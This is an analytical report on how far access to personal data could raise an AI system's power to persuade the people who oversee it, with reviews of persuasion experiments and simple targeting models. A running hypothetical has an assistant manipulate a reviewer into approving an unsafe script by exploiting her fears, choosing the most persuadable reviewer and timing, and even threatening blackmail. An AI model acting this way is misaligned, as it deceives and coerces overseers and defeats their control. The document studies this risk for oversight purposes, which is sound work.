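# How much does personal data amplify AI persuasion of the people who oversee it?

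## The question and the terms it uses

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, wishes or actions through text or speech that an AI system produces. Most research on it concerns politics and advertising. It also matters for keeping AI systems under control, because people still decide much of what those systems may do by rating answers, reviewing code, auditing models and granting permissions. An AI system that could persuade these people would weaken their oversight. Many AI systems can now also read what the people around them write, and it is unclear how much more persuasive this makes them.

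Suppose an AI assistant asks a reviewer at a software company to let it run a script that will change a live customer database. The script is unsafe, and she should refuse. The assistant has eight months of her messages, which show, among other things, that she hates holding up colleagues and that her manager once scolded her in public for blocking a release. How much more likely is she to approve the script than if the assistant knew nothing about her?

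The access in this example is ordinary. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, can draw on a user's documents, emails, calendar, chats and meetings, and Microsoft also offers a memory feature that builds on past conversations. Woodward (2026) announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that consumers could connect Google's Gemini assistant to their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search.

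People can wrongly approve an action without being persuaded to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands among their routine permission prompts, even though nobody argued for those commands. The question is therefore about an increase over the errors people already make.

### Persuasion and manipulation

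Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Some writers also include force and threats, while others limit the word to appeals to reason. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note both uses in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* and take a middle position. They count manipulation as persuasion, along with rational persuasion, which works through facts and sound argument.

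Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they could inspect and accept. Philosophers do not agree on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that each has trouble explaining. Nagging, for instance, looks manipulative but involves no trickery. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, deception or playing on a supposed weakness, is close to the one used here. It covers most of the cases but does not explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

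Personal data can serve either kind of persuasion. The reviewer's messages may show that she worries about losing customer records, so an assistant could open with its backup plan, which gives her a reason she can check. If the same messages show that she fears another public scolding, the assistant could exploit that fear by hinting that the whole team is waiting on her. One message can easily do both. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

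Most persuasion experiments measure how far people's views moved and don't try to separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of tricks. This matters less for the reviewer than it might seem, since a selection of true facts can also lead her to approve an unsafe script.

### Overseers, personal data and personalization

An overseer is a person whose judgment determines what an AI system may do or become. Overseers include reviewers, raters whose scores feed into training, auditors, engineers, managers, and users who click "allow".

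Personal data is any information about the person whom the system is trying to persuade. The legal meaning is about as broad, since the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Studies can therefore differ enormously in what they give the persuader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested charity appeals written for 24 possible profiles, each combining an age band, gender, political side and degree of religiosity. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave language models (AI systems trained on text that write and converse) each participant's opening opinion and written explanation of it, and in some versions also nine demographic and political facts. Both studies supplied far less information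 about each person than eight months of that person's messages would.

Personalization is the use of personal data to shape a message or conversation for one person. Microtargeting, an older term from politics and advertising, also covers messages aimed at narrow groups, and includes choosing messages as well as writing them. Personalization can change a message's style or content. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) uses "style-based" for an AI that adapts how it communicates to a user's preferences or personality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examines contextualization, which frames a message in terms of the recipient's interests and background.

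A generic message is written to persuade anyone, with no data about the recipient. This definition doesn't quite fit a live conversation, because a chatbot that starts with no data about a person can gain some from their replies. If the person objects to an argument, for example, the system can adjust its next reply. El-Sayed and colleagues single out this feature of conversational AI as a new source of risk.

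### What an assistant could do with the data

The assistant could use the reviewer's messages to tailor what it writes. It might stress the drawbacks of delay, copy her clipped style, or mention a past project she was proud of. Most experiments on personal data and persuasion test this kind of tailoring.

The assistant could also use personal data to choose whom to ask and when, without changing the wording. If four reviewers share the work, it could use their past decisions to find the one who approves fastest, and a calendar to find when that person has five minutes between meetings. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* calls this kind of prediction profiling, which it defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. The gain from choosing well could be sizeable even where tailoring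 adds nothing, because a message that moves people by 8 percentage points (pp) on average may move some of them by 2 and others by 14. An experiment that assigns messages at random will not measure this gain, because it does not choose whom to target.

Personal data can also provide leverage. Eight months of messages may contain something to threaten the reviewer with, or reveal a favour that she badly wants. "Approve this, or your manager sees what you wrote about him" is not persuasion, because it changes only the consequences of refusing and gives her no information about the script. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz as saying that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation perverts the way the person reaches a decision. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise put coercion outside persuasion. The border is not perfectly sharp, since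 the encyclopedia lists emotional blackmail as a manipulative tactic, yet even a threat to sulk makes refusing less attractive. Still, we can learn almost nothing about blackmail from experiments in which a model argues with volunteers about politics, whether the effects they find are small or large.

### The personalization premium

The personalization premium is the effect of a personalized message minus the effect of an equally well-made generic one. Suppose a generic message moves people 8 percentage points and a personalized one moves them 9. The total effect of the personalized message is 9 percentage points, while the premium is 1 percentage point, or 12.5% of the generic effect.

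Suppose that 20 out of 100 reviewers would approve the unsafe script with no argument, 28 after a generic argument, and 29 after a personalized one. Cutting off the assistant's access to the reviewers' messages would then prevent one of the 29 wrong approvals. Of the remaining 28, eight would be due to the generic argument and 20 would have happened without any argument.

The percentage can mislead when the generic effect is small. If a generic message moved people 2 pp and its personalized version moved them 3 pp, the premium would still be 1 pp, but the personalized message would be 50% more persuasive. For an overseer, the difference in points matters more because it comes closer to counting additional mistakes.

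The personalized and generic messages must be "equally well-made" to isolate the effect of personal data. If the personalized message comes from a better model, is longer, or took more effort to write, some of the gap is due to those differences. Caffier and colleagues addressed this by giving their human and machine writers the same instructions in both conditions, except that the instructions for the generic appeals left out the lines about the audience.

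### How a persuasion experiment works

The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are a good example of the design. UK adults recruited online rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person either to talk for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to persuade them of a set position, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

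Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. Without it, a researcher could not tell whether the AI had changed people's minds or whether persuadable people had been keener to talk to it. The control group takes care of whatever would have moved opinions anyway, such as the day's news or the mere act of answering twice. To find the premium, a study needs a personalized group and a generic group, and the control group drops out of the sum:

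premium = (personalized − control) − (generic − control) = personalized − generic

Any such estimate has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval. If researchers ran the same experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they do not show that there is none. This distinction matters a great deal for premiums.

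Suppose that final ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points, and that each group has 1,000 people. The interval around the difference between two groups then extends about 1.96 × 25 × √(2/1,000), or 2.2 pp, to either side. That is narrow enough to detect a generic effect of 8 pp but not a premium of 1 pp, whose interval would run from about −1.2 to 3.2. This is one reason to ask people's opinion beforehand as well. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces the unexplained spread from 25 points to 15 and the margin to 1.3 pp. Even then, estimating a premium to within half a point takes nearly 7,000 people in each group. Many studies are much smaller, so one that reports no effect of personalization may have had little chance of detecting one.

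### Compared with what?

A study can compare a personalized AI message with several alternatives, and the choice of alternative determines which question the study answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a personalized AI message moves people 9 pp more than no message does. Measured the same way, a generic AI message moves them 8 pp, one written for a very different kind of person 5 pp, and a message by a human writer 6 pp.

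| Personalized AI message compared with | Gap | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI message | 1 pp | What the personal data adds |
| AI message made for someone else | 4 pp | The gain from a good match plus the harm from a bad one |
| Human persuader | 3 pp | Every difference between the AI and the human, data included |
| No message | 9 pp | The total effect |

Only the comparison in the top row measures the premium. The mismatched comparison can overstate it, even though it keeps almost everything else equal by using messages that are both tailored, but to different people. A message aimed at a devout conservative may put off a secular liberal, and then much of the gap comes from the mismatched message's negative effect. Caffier and colleagues included all three kinds of comparison in one design. In their first experiment, personalized appeals drew more of the donated money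 than mismatched ones but did not raise significantly more than generic ones. If they had used only the mismatched comparison, they would have reported that personalization worked.

Comparing AI with human persuaders also fails to isolate the effect of personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI came out 4.6 percentage points ahead of elite competitive debaters, but speed and command of facts could produce that lead without any personal data. The choice of control group can cause a similar problem. Caffier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on charitable giving that compared personalized chatbot conversations with non-personalized ones on an unrelated topic. The difference between those groups combines the effect of asking for money with the effect of personalizing the request.

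A percentage point can measure opinions, as one point of agreement on the 0 to 100 scale, or decisions, as one person in a hundred acting differently. A change in one doesn't always mean an equal change in the other. If reviewers approve the script only when their confidence in it is above 50, raising everyone's confidence from 30 to 39 would change no decisions. If most of them started at 45, the same nine-point rise would lead most of them to approve it.

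*Personalized to Persuade* found that cues which changed persuasion did not detectably change how much people relied on the AI, so it argues for measuring decisions and including untailored assistants. *Annie, Are You Okay?* is closer in design to the reviewer's situation. Its 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then ranked them again. This tests whether personalization can alter a choice when the advice stays the same.

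### Where the evidence comes from

Theory can put limits on how much a persuader could gain from knowing its target. Experiments measure the actual gain. Early ones tested targeted messages written by people, and more recent ones test single messages from language models and whole conversations with them. Studies of AI persuasion without personal data measure the generic effect, which is the 8 in the example above. Other studies examine what models infer about a user and how their answers shift as a result, including through sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Field tests and incidents add some evidence from outside the laboratory.

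Nearly all participants in these experiments are members of the public. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier work as narrow because most of it covers public policy and uses samples from the US and UK. Somebody paid a small fee to discuss housing policy for ten minutes is in a different position from the reviewer. She knows the subject, her job is to say no, and she may have a checklist or a colleague to consult. But she also deals with the same assistant every day, often in a hurry, and it has a much longer record of her than any survey collects. Almost no study has tested people in her position, so most figures for overseers have to be inferred from figures for the public.

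## Theory: how much a persuader can gain from knowing its target

Psychologists use the term "message matching" for fitting a message to its recipient. A persuader can match the arguments, the wording or the apparent source to the recipient's values, personality or social group. How much an AI system could gain this way depends on how differently people respond to the same message and on how well the system can predict those differences.

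### Why matching might work

People want different things from the same choice. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes a 1985 experiment by Snyder and DeBono with two kinds of advertisement. Ads about a product's image worked better on people who care a lot about social approval, while ads about its quality worked better on people who prefer to follow their own values. In the case of the reviewer and the database script, the assistant would find out whether she worries more about delays or lost records, and focus its argument on that worry.

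Personal data can also reveal an objection before the person raises it. If a reviewer once complained about a script that nobody could undo, the assistant can begin its message by explaining how to undo the new one. Without that data, the assistant has to guess which objections matter, or write a longer message that answers all of them.

Familiarity might build trust too. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), marketing researcher Jake Teeny says AI can win trust by appealing to people's desire to be understood. Much of the evidence is correlational. *Personalized to Persuade* found more trust among frequent users of AI, but people who trust AI may simply use it more. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, found larger effects among participants who trusted and felt connected to their assigned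 creators. Participants gave these ratings after watching, so persuasion could have raised the ratings.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied an assistant's track record. Participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with an AI that was always right, always wrong or a mixture. A good record did not increase trust. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and did so less only when they learned that it had been wrong. Without that feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded people at least as often as one that was always right (48% against 38% of the time). Five short conversations are weak evidence about the effect of eight months with an assistant, but they suggest that people may trust one without knowing it for long.

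The largest body of evidence on matching comes from *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 702 experiments on messages matched to people's motives. Matched messages had an average advantage of r = 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation was 0.17 when the comparison was a generic message, and 0.14 when researchers inferred people's motives from some other trait, as an AI reading someone's messages would often have to do. Earlier reviews of matching to demographics or beliefs mostly found correlations below 0.10.

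Taken at face value, 0.17 is a very large premium, equivalent to more than 8 percentage points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. But it should not be applied to overseers without allowing for what the experiments tested. Effects were larger for consumer choices than for health, and larger for short messages seen once. Many of the results that tested whether a match mattered were only just statistically significant, which can be a sign of selective publication, although Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little evidence that this changed their conclusions. Results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find that matching backfires.

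### The elaboration likelihood model

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the best-known theory of when matching should help. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. According to the model, people want to hold correct opinions but cannot examine everything closely, so how much thought they give a message depends on their motivation and ability. Personal relevance and responsibility increase motivation. Knowledge of the subject increases ability, and distraction reduces it.

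People who think hard take what the model calls the central route, where only strong arguments persuade them. People who think little take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the source is an expert. Opinions formed by the central route last longer and predict behaviour better.

Briñol and Petty describe a 1981 experiment in which students read a proposal for a new exam policy. When the policy was due to start the next year, strong arguments persuaded the students more than weak ones, and the source's expertise made no difference. When the policy was ten years away and would not affect them, only the source's expertise mattered. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern for magazine advertisements, with celebrities in place of experts.

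The model's prediction for a matched message depends on how hard the recipient is already thinking:

- Someone who is thinking little may treat the match as a cue: this fits my values, so it must be good.
- Someone who is thinking hard may have more favourable thoughts about a message that suits them.
- Someone in between may start to think harder because the message seems relevant. This helps a strong argument and hurts a weak one, as Petty and Wegener found in a 1998 experiment that varied both the match and the quality of the arguments.

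So an assistant with a weak argument for its script could hurt its chances of approval by making the message feel relevant to a reviewer who was about to skim it. If she is too rushed to think at all, the same message might easily win her approval.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because the model can fit almost any result unless researchers establish beforehand how hard people will think. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter that supports the main prediction about argument quality, but also cites critics who consider the model hard to falsify. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customized messages nor conversations designed to encourage elaboration were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message from GPT-4. They leave open whether harder-to-obtain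 information or repeated contact would be more persuasive.

### How much people differ

Matching messages to people cannot help if everyone responds to each message in the same way. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) uses a series of randomized trials to argue that people's views rarely, if ever, move away from information they dislike. In a draft of the book, Coppock makes the stronger claim that everyone's views move in the same direction by about the same amount.

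Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points across the 59 experiments. That standard deviation does not directly measure how much the effect varies between people, but Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. Similarly, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as biased against their party, and that the loss did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

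Similar group averages can hide large individual differences. An advertisement might move one Democrat by 5 points and another by −3, and a persuader who knew only their party couldn't tell them apart. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) finds much more variation in data on NTV, an anti-Putin television channel, and the Russian parliamentary election of 1999. It estimates that the channel's power to turn viewers against the party Unity was about 90% among people who were not very reluctant to watch it and 54% among people who were very reluctant. These estimates rely on a statistical model and differences in signal strength, so they need stronger assumptions than a randomized trial does.

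Even large differences are useless to a persuader that cannot predict them. Jones and colleagues found that a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion barely predicted whom the AI would persuade, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Predicting which messages work is difficult too. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements and found that common theories of what makes them persuasive were of limited use.

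Visible tailoring can also put people off. Kellogg Insight warns that it may feel invasive, and *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) discusses cases in which matching backfired. A reviewer who notices the assistant alluding to her public scolding has a new reason to distrust it.

### The gain from choosing the message

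A simple model shows how variation and prediction combine. Suppose a persuader has two messages, A and B, that work equally well on average. For each person, let D be the effect of A minus the effect of B. D averages zero across people and has a standard deviation of σ. The persuader's predictions of D have a correlation of ρ with the true values, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction.

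Sending A to everyone is the generic strategy. The persuader improves on it by switching people to B when the predicted D is negative. If the variables are normal, the expected D for a person is ρσZ, where Z is that person's prediction in standard units. Half of the people have a negative Z, and switching one of them gains ρσ|Z| on average. The mean of |Z| is √(2/π), so the gain across everyone is:

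gain = ½ × ρσ × √(2/π) = ρσ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4ρσ

Suppose σ is 3 pp, so that A beats B by more than 3 points for about one person in six and loses by more than 3 for another one in six. With ρ = 0.3, tailoring gains about 0.36 pp, compared with about 1.2 pp for perfect prediction. If A is 1 point better on average, the gain with ρ = 0.3 shrinks to 0.06 pp, because the persuader seldom predicts that B would work better for someone.

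Nobody can observe D directly, because a person who has read A can no longer respond to B as if they hadn't. But the formula depends only on ρσ, the spread of the predictable differences, which experiments can estimate for any trait they measure.

In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) showed 1,101 Americans, spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, an appeal for a fictional crime-prevention charity in liberal, conservative or neutral terms. Political orientation predicted large differences between responses to the liberal and conservative appeals, and ρσ was nearly 0.8 standard deviations of attitude. But a rough calculation from the regression results suggests that giving each person whichever of these two appeals worked better for their orientation would have been no more persuasive on average than giving everyone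 the neutral one.

The reason is that mismatched appeals reduced liking for the charity far more than matched appeals increased it. The model fitted to the data predicts that moderate liberals would like the charity 1.05 standard deviations less after the conservative appeal than after the neutral one, but only 0.07 more after the liberal appeal. By the same rough calculation, a persuader who sent partisan appeals only to strong partisans and the neutral appeal to everyone else would gain about 0.06 standard deviations, or 1.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25.

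### The gain from choosing the person

A persuader who needs only one person's agreement can also choose whom to approach. Suppose that the effect of a single message varies across people with standard deviation s, and that predictions of each person's persuadability again have a correlation of ρ with the truth. Someone whose prediction is z standard units above average will, on average, be ρsz more persuadable than average. If the persuader picks the highest prediction among N people, the average z is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

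gain = ρs × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

The expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 people and 1.87 for 20. With both σ and s at 3 pp, the gains compare as follows.

| What the persuader chooses | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two messages | 0.36 pp | 1.2 pp |
| The most persuadable of 10 people | 1.4 pp | 4.6 pp |
| The most persuadable of 20 people | 1.7 pp | 5.6 pp |

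Choosing whom to persuade gains more here partly because there are more people to choose from. The advantage disappears for a persuader who has to win over everyone, such as one seeking a unanimous vote. The advantage could be larger than the table shows if the persuader also considers how likely each person is to agree without persuasion, since that may vary much more than the effect of a message. Kellogg Insight likewise describes AI as more useful, for now, for targeting advertisements than for personalizing them.

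### What the formulas leave out

The figures of 3 pp and 0.3 are illustrations, not estimates for any real system. The model also assumes a fixed stock of messages, like the one Tappin and colleagues used to test political targeting, whereas a language model can write a new message for each person. Increasing the size of the stock gives some idea of how much this might add. At ρ = 0.3, the gain rises from 0.36 pp to about 1 pp with ten equally good messages whose effects vary independently, and to 1.6 pp with a hundred. This may still leave out the most important advantage of a new message, which is that it could use a fact that applies to only one person. For example, if the reviewer wrote last week that nobody uses the database any more, the assistant can quote her.

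Facts like that also make the assumption of normality less plausible. Suppose one reviewer in fifty has a fear that would make her 50 pp more likely to approve if the assistant exploited it. Finding and exploiting every such case would raise the average approval rate by only 1 pp, so an experiment could easily miss the effect. But an assistant that could choose its reviewer could seek out one with that fear.

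The formulas also don't cover repeated contact. An assistant that makes hundreds of requests can learn from each answer, so ρ may rise over time. Trust may also grow over months, which would make every later message more effective, including generic ones. But repeated contact can help the overseer too. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who found out after each conversation whether the AI had been right followed an AI that was consistently wrong only 21% of the time.

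## Experiments with targeted messages written by people

Before language models, tailoring was expensive because people had to write every message. Researchers and campaigns therefore wrote a few versions and used data to decide who saw which, as in the model with a fixed stock of messages. Many of their experiments compared matched messages with mismatched ones rather than generic ones.

### Advertisements matched to personality

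In the best-known experiments, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people (*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, 2017). They inferred personality from Facebook Likes, without testing the people they targeted, by using a database of millions of other users' Likes and scores on a 100-question personality test. For each trait, they picked the ten Likes whose fans scored highest on average and the ten whose fans scored lowest. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes, so an ad aimed at fans of "Stargate" would tend to reach introverts, and one aimed at fans of "Making People Laugh" would tend to reach extraverts.

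The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some ads were tailored to extraverts and others to introverts, and the researchers aimed both kinds at both audiences. Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, although they were no more likely to click. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, using openness to experience, a trait that covers curiosity and a taste for novelty. Matching raised installs by a factor of 1.31 among people low in openness, but made little difference among people high in it.

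Only the third campaign compared a tailored ad with an ordinary one. A company was already advertising a bubble-shooting game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. Its standard ad began "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action. The researchers wrote a calmer ad that began "Phew! Hard day?", and it produced 1.30 times as many clicks and 1.15 times as many installs as the standard one.

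| Campaign | Tailored ad compared with | Ratio of purchases or installs | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Mismatched ad | 1.54 | 0.005 |
| Crossword app | Mismatched ad | 1.31 | 0.15 |
| Bubble-shooting game | Company's standard ad | 1.15 | 0.05 |

The widely quoted gain of up to 50% in purchases therefore comes from comparing matching ads with mismatched ones, and from a very small base. About 15 of every 100,000 women who saw a matching beauty ad bought something, compared with about 10 of every 100,000 who saw a mismatched one. Even the 15% gain in the third campaign may not be due to matching alone. The standard ad's promise of intense action could have put introverts off, and the calmer ad could have been better in general. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that general appeal does not explain the whole difference.

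The researchers consider their results conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like rather than a full history. But they picked the most extreme Likes at each end of a trait, and people in the middle would probably respond less to matching.

A more serious problem is how Facebook delivers ads. Within the audience that an advertiser selects, its delivery system shows each ad more often to the people it predicts will respond. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that this breaks random assignment. Suppose the system showed the introverted ad to introverts who often buy make-up, and the extraverted ad to introverts who rarely do. The matching ad would then sell more even if matching ads to personality made them no more persuasive.

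Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. The design of the first two campaigns gives some protection, because each ad matched one audience and mismatched the other. If one ad reached keener shoppers in both audiences, this advantage would cancel out. But the system could still create a false matching effect if it optimized each combination of ad and audience separately and so selected different kinds of people for each. Matz and her colleagues controlled for age, which would not remove differences in, say, shopping habits. Delivery was also very uneven in the second campaign, where the ad for open people reached 29,277 people in the open audience and only 8,926 in the other. This unevenness doesn't prove that the groups differed in other ways, but it shows that the campaign was not a simple randomized trial.

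If the objection is right, the campaigns partly measured how well Facebook finds buyers. That gain would come from choosing the person, and the theory suggests it can be larger than the gain from choosing the message.

Much of the popular belief in psychological targeting comes from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data. Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, mention its alleged influence on the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum. Whether its targeting worked is unknown, because no public experiment has compared its messages with generic ones. Michal Kosinski, who co-authored the Facebook experiments and never worked for the firm, says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the scandal that such targeting is effective. However, those experiments used ads for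 make-up and phone apps, so they are weak evidence about whether targeting changed an election.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

The three Facebook campaigns differed in too many ways to show how much the choice of comparison matters. The review of 702 experiments by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues gives a better idea. It found an average advantage for matched messages of r = 0.20 across several kinds of comparison. The review and its supplement also estimate the advantage for each kind, first with a single statistical model fitted to nearly all the studies and then with a separate analysis of each group.

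| Matched message compared with | r, single model | r, separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| A message unrelated to those motives | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| A generic message | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| A message that mixes several appeals | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Both methods put the advantage over a generic message well below the advantage over a conflicting one, but they differ on how far below. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the lower estimate is about 5 points and the higher one is more than 8. The single model assumes that results vary equally in every group. Results against generic messages varied less than average, so the separate analysis gives more weight to large trials, which mostly found small effects. This probably explains much of the difference.

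The separate estimate has weaknesses too. It comes from 52 studies, and more than half of its results concern self-reported behaviour, such as eating or smoking. Only six of the studies measured attitudes, and their average effect of 0.24 has a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.59. Eleven studies observed what people did, which is the closest measure here to a reviewer's decision. Their average effect was 0.08, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.20.

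A correlation of 0.08 can be large enough to matter. Suppose again that 28 out of 100 reviewers would approve the unsafe script after a generic argument. Under the standard conversion from correlations to odds, an advantage of 0.08 would raise this to about 34. The ends of the confidence interval would give 25 and 45. So we can't tell from these eleven studies whether matching would produce several more wrong approvals per hundred or none. None of the studies tested people whose job was to refuse unsafe requests.

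Generic messages can compete with targeted ones because people write them to suit the average person. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that American advertisements commonly appeal to individualism, which already suits much of their audience. They argue that if 90% of a population share a motive, a single message aimed at that motive could do nearly as well as a set of tailored ones. A team of reviewers could be such a population, since they do the same job under the same rules. An assistant might not need personal data to guess that most of them dislike delays.

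The low figure for mixed appeals is also relevant, because a persuader who doesn't know what someone cares about can mention several things. The text gets longer, but the persuader may lose little by not knowing. However, the figure comes from only ten studies, and its interval just includes zero.

The choice of comparison also affects what we can conclude about defences. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) compared political ads that matched participants' openness to experience with ads that did not. Matching ads kept their advantage even when the researchers warned people about the targeting, which suggests that telling overseers about personalization may not protect them. But if the advantage arose partly because people disliked mismatched ads, we would not expect a warning about targeting to remove that part.

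The effects of matching also seem to fade. The average correlation was 0.21 in studies that measured persuasion on the same day and 0.05 in those that measured it one to six months later. Hardly any studies measured the same outcome at both times, and the later measurements came largely from trials on smoking and other habits, so the figures do not show how quickly a given effect fades. Fading would not help a reviewer who has to approve or refuse a script within a few minutes.

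### Choosing political messages by machine

In most matching experiments, the researchers decide in advance which message suits which person. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, used machine learning to decide. Their method had three steps:

1. They showed people randomly chosen messages about a US policy and measured how far each message changed opinions.
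2. They trained a model on the results to predict which message would work best on a person with given characteristics.
3. They randomly assigned new participants to one of several strategies. Some participants saw the message that the model picked for them, and others saw either the message that had worked best on average or one chosen at random.

This design avoids the main weaknesses of the Facebook campaigns because the researchers controlled which messages people saw and compared targeting with the generic message that worked best on average. That comparison is stricter than is needed to measure the personalization premium.

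In the first study, all the messages about a policy aimed to change the same opinion, and targeting was on average about 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. Most of this advantage came from one of the two policies tested. In the second study, the model chose both which policy to talk about and what to show people, and targeting had a smaller advantage.

The gain is probably modest in percentage points. If an untargeted message moved opinion by 2 pp, a 70% advantage would add 1.4 pp. That is well above the 0.36 pp in the earlier illustration with two messages, and closer to the 1 pp with ten messages. A campaign that can send millions of messages might find this gain very valuable.

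David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute gave as much advantage as targeting on more than one. According to Behl and Zarbock, that one attribute was party affiliation. MIT Sloan lists ideology, age and moral values as examples of attributes that brought no further benefit in combination. The extra attributes did not noticeably improve the predictions in the formula for choosing a message.

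One possible reason is that people who share a party respond to these messages in much the same way. Another is that their responses differ, but the differences are too hard to learn. Suppose a campaign tests ten messages on 8,000 people and divides them by two age groups, two ideologies and two sets of moral values. Each of the 80 combinations of message and group then has 100 people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for each combination is about 5 points, which is larger than most of the effects the campaign is looking for. An assistant that asks one team for approvals would have far fewer people to learn from, although it could observe each of them many times.

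The result for extra data was different in the matching experiments. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that, in the experiments that compared the two, messages matched to many characteristics were more persuasive than messages matched to fewer, by an average of 0.16 in the single model and 0.09 in the separate analysis of 28 studies. Most of the people in these studies were in trials that measured self-reported behaviour, nearly always about health. Health programmes often ask people about their reasons and obstacles, then write advice that responds to the answers. For example, a smoker who wants to quit for her children can receive a message about her children. Each new fact gives the writer something to say, whereas in the political experiments it could only help the model choose among existing messages.

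If this explanation is right, the finding that one attribute is enough applies to persuaders who choose from a fixed set of messages. It offers little reassurance about a system that can write new messages, as language models easily can.

### How much political advertisements vary

Targeting by party helped for at least one of the policies that Tappin and colleagues tested. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found much less potential for targeting in their 2020 study of presidential advertising. They repeated their experiment weekly during the 2016 campaign, with new participants and current ads, because many people had argued that small average effects might hide large effects in some circumstances. The effects stayed small across different sponsors, for both attack and positive ads, in battleground states and elsewhere, in the primaries and the general election, and in early and late weeks.

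Viewers' party also made little difference, so a persuader would gain mainly from knowing which ad worked best overall. They could learn this by testing the ads, without any data about the viewers.

Hewitt and colleagues analysed an archive of 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. The archive includes every experiment run on the platform, so unlike most literature reviews, it does not depend on which results people chose to publish. The ads differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, so a campaign could gain by testing several and showing everyone the winner. An AI system that sends many requests for approval could similarly test its arguments and reuse the most persuasive one, even without access to anyone's messages.

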